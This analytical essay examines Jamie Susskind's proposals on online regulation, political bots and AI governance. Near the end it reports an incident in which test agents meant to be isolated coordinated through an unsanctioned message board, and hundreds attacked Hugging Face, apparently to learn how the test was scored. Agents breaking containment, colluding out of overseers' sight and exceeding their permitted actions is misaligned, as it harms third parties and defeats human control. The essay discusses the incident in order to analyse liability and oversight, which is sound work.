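The American message board 4chan has openly refused to pay its £520,000 fine. When Ofcom asked again for the money, the site's lawyer replied with an AI-generated image of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, Tsai (2026) quotes the same lawyer as saying that a US federal judge's remarks show that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America. He is not neutral, and he acknowledges that the remarks were not part of the court's binding decision. But bills now before Congress would let Americans sue foreign regulators, which may make fines even harder to collect.

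The Act's purpose is to change what companies do, so unpaid fines don't prove that it has failed. Tsai also quotes the political website Guido Fawkes, which reported that four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. Blocking keeps many British users away from a dangerous site, though some will get round it. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced the checks.

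Larger companies will be a better test of Susskind's plan, since they have more power and more to lose. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had begun sending quarterly reports on how it handles user-reported hate and terror content. A few weeks earlier, Ofcom (2026) had opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub. In *Oral evidence* (2026) to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said the organisation had added 450 people for online safety, had spent a year and a half writing codes and was only now turning to compliance. He named X as a company that had already changed.

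Results for children are less encouraging. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child-safety duties took effect. Nine months is a short time, and the duties may still work. But Susskind judges regulation by whether it does better than what came before, and by this measure the Act had not yet done so.

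Ofcom's difficulties also show a weakness in ranking platforms mainly by size. Large platforms have the most influence over politics, but some of the most dangerous sites are small, foreign and almost impossible to fine. Ofcom suggested that courts should be able to restrict a site for not paying a fine, and to make urgent temporary orders when Ofcom has grounds to suspect a breach and serious harm is likely. It also raised the idea of being able to demand urgent action without going to court. These changes would speed up enforcement but let the state act on less proof, which Susskind warns against in his parsimony principle. Keeping the decision with a court would be the better compromise.

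### National rules and foreign companies

Susskind prefers national rules to waiting for a global agreement. In Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jamie Susskind* (2022), he said he didn't expect China and the United States to agree on how to regulate social media in his lifetime. He also doesn't think global rules would be desirable, because democracies disagree about speech and each should govern itself. He notes that companies already adapt to local law, for instance by hiding swastikas from users in Germany. A strict country may lose business to a lenient one, but a large market can raise standards elsewhere. When California limited car emissions, German manufacturers changed the cars they sold there.

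The Clearview case tests how far national law can reach. Clearview is an American company that collects images of faces from the public internet and sells searches of its database of tens of billions of images. A client such as a police force uploads a photograph and receives similar faces with related information. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the UK Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed, and a lower tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. Slaughter and May explain that the tribunal reasoned that data protection law did not apply to the activities of the foreign governments Clearview served.

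In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). It held that automatically collecting and sorting data for later use can count as monitoring people's behaviour, even if no human is watching. It also held that the law can cover a company whose work relates to monitoring by its clients, and that serving foreign states did not put Clearview outside the law. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the penalties were justified.

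Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which listed it for 19 to 21 October 2026. According to the campaign group Privacy International, as reported in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the judges must decide whether Clearview monitors people itself, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. No judgment had appeared by early December.

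Susskind appeared for the regulator in both courts. His submissions are not evidence of his personal views, because a barrister argues the client's case. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial* (Crane, 2026) lists three barristers from Susskind's chambers for the regulator and three for Clearview.

If the ruling stands, it supports his view that a country can regulate a foreign company without a treaty. It gives less support to purely national rule-making, since Britain inherited the relevant law from the European Union. More than four years after the fine, no court has decided whether Clearview deserved it. Varghese's doubt about jurisdiction is partly right, since a country may win in court and still collect nothing from a company with no staff or money there.

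National rules can also affect people in other countries. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview says an order to delete data could end its business. If that is true, a British decision could take a tool away from American police, even though American voters had no say in it. Susskind counts this sort of influence as an advantage when California sets car standards, but it is hard to reconcile with his belief that each democracy should choose its own rules.

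### Mergers and citizens' panels

Susskind would change antitrust law so that regulators could consider media diversity and concentrated power as well as economic harm. If two free news apps wanted to merge, a regulator concerned only with prices might see no problem, but one using Susskind's test could object that a single owner would choose the news for most of the country. Susskind says he doesn't care whether people call this antitrust law. The greater concern is the discretion it gives the government. A government that disliked an owner's politics could block a merger and cite media diversity, so the law would need to define the harm and let companies challenge the decision in court.

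He also thinks ordinary citizens should help judge such mergers through deliberative mini-publics. Officials would choose five to 500 people, rather like a jury, to serve for a weekend or several months. The panel would hear evidence and discuss it under rules that gave everyone a chance to speak. Its conclusions would supplement the work of elected politicians. Susskind thinks members might need anonymity and that trying to influence them improperly should perhaps be a crime, though he admits he hasn't worked out the legal framework.

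Susskind says research shows that citizens' panels have a high degree of success with difficult problems, and he cites Ireland's work on abortion. In 2017, 64% of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted to recommend allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. The next year, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly had reached a position close to the public's on a subject politicians had avoided for decades. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the assembly changed many voters' minds, or that a panel would do well on a technology merger. The abortion debate is largely about moral questions that citizens already understand, while a decision on a merger may depend on market forecasts and on evidence that the companies supply. Ireland also settled the matter by referendum, a method Susskind dislikes because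 it encourages people to talk past each other.

Ireland's politicians had to agree to hold the assembly and then to act on its advice. Huminski thinks Susskind neglects the need for this kind of political agreement. He admires the book's philosophy but calls its programme highly idealised, because American legislators are divided, often understand little about technology and face well-funded lobbyists. Britain and the European Union have since passed ambitious laws for online platforms, so his criticism is too pessimistic about democracies in general. It is more convincing about the United States, where many of the largest companies are based and where Congress is considering whether to protect them from foreign regulators.

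## What he says about regulating artificial intelligence

In December 2018, a month after the US midterm elections, Susskind published *Chatbots Are a Danger to Democracy* in The New York Times. He warned about political chatbots, programs that post on social media while posing as people. Most of them could only repeat slogans at the time, and even Mitsuku, an award-winning chatbot, replied that it had never heard of the midterms. Susskind thought this didn't matter because political bots could still affect a debate by posting so much.

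Susskind estimated that bots had started about 60% of the online chatter about a caravan of Central American migrants and had written around a fifth of all tweets about the 2016 presidential election. He added that after the journalist Jamal Khashoggi disappeared, a phrase declaring trust in the Saudi crown prince appeared in 250,000 tweets in a single day, and he thought bots had probably produced most of the messages supporting the prince. These figures measure the volume of posts and don't show whether the posts changed any reader's mind.

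Susskind was more worried about future bots. Democracy Digest's *Civic technology* quotes him as saying that people might stop joining debates if their contributions were "ripped to shreds within seconds by a thousand digital adversaries". In an essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*, he expected these bots to have faces, voices and personalities designed to persuade, and thought the rich would own the best ones. He also hoped that bots built for the public good might make debate better informed.

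### Rules for political bots

The bluntest rule Susskind considered would ban bots from forums where important political speech takes place and punish the people responsible. A milder rule would require every bot to register publicly, identify itself as a bot and name its owner. Platforms would do most of the work of finding offenders. He also suggested limiting how often a bot could post in a day or reply to the same person. "Moderator-bots" could challenge other bots to give recognised sources for their claims within seconds, and platforms would remove those that failed.

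An essay in BuzzFeed News points out that hundreds of bots can make a fringe opinion trend, and a label on each account does little about their combined effect. Susskind's daily limit on posts deals with volume more directly, but a campaign could get around it by using more bots. If each bot could post 20 times a day, sending 250,000 tweets in a day would take 12,500 accounts, which a determined government could create. A platform would therefore also have to limit the number of bots each owner could run, which would require knowing who the owners are.

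Checking whether an account is a bot could harm people who aren't bots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* argues that careless laws on labelling bots could threaten anonymity and lead to the removal of lawful human speech. Somebody accused of being a bot may have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise, which is dangerous for a whistleblower. Susskind takes this danger seriously, and told Bristol Ideas that he wouldn't want one rule on anonymity for the whole of society.

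California's narrower law, which took effect in 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Readers discussing Susskind's article in the comments on Schneier's *Security Risks of Chatbots* (2018) noted that the law didn't require platforms to look for undisclosed bots, although its sponsor had wanted that. The law protects anonymous speakers better than Susskind's plan would, but it is much harder to enforce.

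Later evidence supports his fear of persuasive machines more than his choice of rules. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 AI models, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less, which gives reason to doubt the more dramatic claims about Cambridge Analytica. The most persuasive methods worked by filling the conversation with factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate. Such a model could immediately answer a moderator-bot's request for a source, so the moderator would need to check whether the source supported the claim. The experiments probably overstate what a bot could do on a busy social network, where people can scroll past it.

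An Iranian influence campaign that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 also fits the 2018 proposals badly. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the operators invented seven journalists, and that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. A daily limit on bots would have reduced the comments but not the articles, because people ran the campaign and used AI to help them write. Susskind's demand that readers know who is behind a message would have been more useful here than his limits on automated accounts.

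### AI in government

Susskind also asked in 2018 how much of government's work AI should do. Citizens might vote on several policies a day by phone, or pass their vote on a particular subject to people they trust, which is called liquid democracy. He gave the Carnegie Council the example of a citizen letting a group of doctors and nurses decide their vote about a local hospital. A citizen might also leave the vote to an AI. Drawing on the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, he imagined systems that used data about a person's life and values to vote for them hundreds or thousands of times a day. He raised the possibility of AI deciding some areas of public policy outright. In a Fast Company article quoted in Mind Matters' *Should robots run for office?*, he added that AI might help to draft laws and eventually stand for technical posts in government.

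Denyse O'Leary, a critic at Mind Matters, took this as a tech analyst's wish to impose order on an unruly political system. That is unfair, because Susskind introduced the case for AI voting as how "the argument might run" and described constant voting by phone as possible "if not necessarily desirable". He told the Carnegie Council that many people were horrified by these ideas but would have to debate them anyway.

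AI voting has some merit, because most citizens don't have time to study a hundred policies and many don't vote at all. But records of what people have done are a poor guide to what they would think after hearing a good argument, and Susskind wants a democracy in which people listen and change their minds. An AI system's errors would also be harder to correct than those of human voters, which partly cancel out. Suppose ten million people vote on a policy and three million of them leave the decision to the same AI system. If it misreads 4% of them, always in the same direction, 120,000 votes go to the wrong side and the margin shifts by 2.4 percentage points. Anyone who could introduce such an error on purpose would have the unaccountable power that republicans oppose.

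A more modest use is to have AI help citizens with long and complicated ballots. Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0* suggests voting proxies for this, but says many people would probably object to anything close to giving AI a vote. An assistant that explained the options and left the vote to the citizen would avoid some of these objections, though its owner could still slant the explanations.

Susskind endorsed using AI for routine administration, such as managing a city's electricity, monitoring tax compliance and paying benefits. He said he would rather receive a payment on time from a faceless system than late from a friendly but incompetent official. But he saw "a strong and principled argument" for a complete ban in public administration on systems that even their engineers can't explain.

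Taken literally, that would exclude most modern AI from government. In *The Digital Republic*, Susskind is more willing to judge an opaque system by testing its results. This can work for an AI that manages an electricity grid, because the city can check whether the lights stay on and what the power costs, but a person refused a benefit needs a reason they can challenge.

### The 2023 article

In spring 2023 Susskind wrote about AI regulation as a whole in the Financial Times (11KBW, *Jamie Susskind wrote for the Financial Times on the future of AI*, 2023). More than a thousand people from academia, politics and the technology industry had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on training certain AI systems. They said that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" and that the systems could pose profound risks to humanity. On the same day, the British government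 published a white paper on AI that discussed economic growth at length but such risks only briefly. It proposed very light regulation and warned against burdens that could stifle innovation.

In *We need a much more sophisticated debate about AI*, Susskind compared the two documents to "alternate realities". He wrote that if the signatories were right, the government's approach was irresponsible as well as wrong. He did not say they were right, and he thought reasonable, well-informed people held both views.

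He still thought the two sides could agree on how to argue about regulation. He thought they should avoid basing the case for or against it on one crisis, technology, person or company, such as Cambridge Analytica, GPT-4, Elon Musk or Meta. Each provokes its own strong feelings, and another soon takes its place. A sound system of rules would rest on assumptions general enough to remain valid when that happens.

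This is good advice for permanent legislation, and it suits the general professional duties Susskind proposes elsewhere. But it is less neutral than he suggests. A moratorium has to specify which systems it covers, and the one proposed in the open letter would have covered systems more powerful than GPT-4. A general duty to act responsibly lasts longer but doesn't explicitly require a laboratory to stop a particular training run. People who fear that the next system will be dangerous have reason to prefer a crude rule that applies now.

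According to 11KBW (2024), Susskind returned to the subject in a March 2024 podcast, discussing the urgent need for leaders to address AI's effects on society. His latest public discussion of AI regulation appears to be HSF Kramer's *Public Law Podcast Episode 16*, from later in 2024, which compared the Conservatives' approach with Labour's expected approach. The podcast's summary quotes the view that AI is governable, even if the concepts that have governed executive power may no longer be adequate.

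### Catastrophe and slowing down

*Future Politics* mostly leaves AI catastrophe aside. Susskind told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that an AI takeover "might happen in due course", but he was interested in the period before that, while particular people still controlled the technology.

In 2022 he told Bristol Ideas that "just sometimes" it might be necessary to put the brakes on before somebody built or released an "earth-destroying technology". In April 2023 Democracy Paradox asked him whether proper regulation meant putting the brakes on some current uses of AI. He said he didn't want to, because he was excited about the benefits and didn't want to hold back progress unnecessarily. He thought the problem was that governments lacked money, knowledge and political will, and he wanted to improve them.

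These answers are compatible because the 2022 exception was for technology that could destroy the world, while the 2023 question was about applications already in use. Susskind therefore opposes slowing AI down as a general policy but allows for it in an extreme case. He hasn't said what evidence would show that such a case had arrived, which anyone applying his ideas to advanced AI would need to know.

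Supporters of a pause have more evidence than they did in 2023. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. Better regulation has limited use if nobody can tell whether a system is safe, because regulators would have no reliable test to enforce. Susskind's complaint that governments are slow and ill-informed also supports a pause, which would give them time to improve.

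The white paper's talk of burdens undersells the case for light regulation. AI already helps people with their work and research, so delay does harm even if nobody can see the discoveries it prevents. Lawmakers may also write detailed rules for a kind of system that companies soon abandon. Existing regulators can deal with harms in medicine, finance or employment, where they know the subject. A country that paused alone would lose some influence over AI while companies elsewhere carried on.

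These arguments are persuasive for ordinary uses of AI, where a regulator can see a mistake and correct it, but much weaker for a system that might cause irreversible harm before anyone understood it. Enforcing a pause, however, would take a capable government with detailed knowledge of what laboratories were doing, which Susskind says is missing. A government with that knowledge might use it against its opponents, so he would also want limits on its power.

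In Britain, Labour promised a middle course in its 2024 manifesto, with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This resembles Susskind's plan for social media, which puts the heaviest duties on the riskiest platforms. Small firms would be exempt, which answers the complaint that regulation crushes them. A stronger objection is that most of the companies covered are American and train their models abroad. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it could do little about a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

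That is a reason to want international rules, which Susskind has generally doubted. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) compares AI with the atomic bomb and argues that everyone has a right to take part in debates about managing dangerous technologies. Susskind would agree that the public has this right. His case for national rules rests largely on examples such as Holocaust denial, which democracies reasonably regulate differently. But no democracy wants to lose control of an AI system, and a country with strict rules could still be harmed by an accident in a country with lax ones. His moral objection to global rules is therefore weak here, though agreement would be difficult.

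### Outside assessors at the AI companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

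Susskind's known remarks on AI predate these arrangements, but the test he applied to Facebook's Oversight Board, which exists only by the company's choice, also applies to them. He told Bristol Ideas that when good behaviour is optional, companies do as little as they can get away with, because they usually put their commercial interests first. He added that several companies' ethics panels had collapsed after proving powerless or full of the industry's allies.

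The assessors are a clear improvement on such panels because they come from outside, see how the companies work and can publish criticism. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners get their powers from the law, so a bank can't decide to stop having them. The AI companies chose to admit their assessors and agreed the terms, so by Susskind's test the arrangement still depends on goodwill.

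A law could fix this by giving assessors a right of access, letting a regulator choose them and requiring companies to respond to serious findings. Ending the voluntary scheme before such a law exists would be a mistake, because assessors can learn now which records and tests are useful, and lawmakers could then write better rules. But assessors who depend on a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it, so their favourable reports deserve less trust than their critical ones.

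### AI agents that act against their owners' wishes

All of Susskind's proposals assume that somebody is in charge. He wrote in the Berggruen essay that every digital system has a human designer, owner or controller who "ultimately decides (or fails to decide)" its moral direction. He told the Carnegie Council that owners keep ultimate control of algorithms even when they don't understand how they work. That assumption is harder to believe with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

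In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. No manager at OpenAI had chosen the target, and the agents seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how the test was scored.

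Under Susskind's theory, OpenAI should still answer for the attack. It built the agents, set up the test and failed to contain them, and his rule that an operator can't use the opacity of its own system as a defence fits the case well. English law similarly makes the keeper of a dangerous animal, such as a tiger, generally liable for the harm it does, even if they took care and never wanted it to hurt anyone.

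But holding the owner responsible doesn't give anyone control of the agent. Republican theory is about people with too much power, whereas OpenAI had too little power over agents that ignored its limits. Fines and lawsuits can make a company more careful, but they work only if it knows how to prevent a repetition and the damage is small enough to repair or pay for. Susskind suggested in 2018 that machines can move too fast for human overseers, so algorithms might be the best way to monitor other algorithms, provided that people kept ultimate oversight. That would help with fast agents, though the monitoring agents might also disobey.

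A regulator would have to refuse permission to train or release the most dangerous systems unless the company could show that it could keep control of them. This is a natural extension of Susskind's burden of proof. It would also make the brakes he thought necessary "just sometimes" a regular part of the law.
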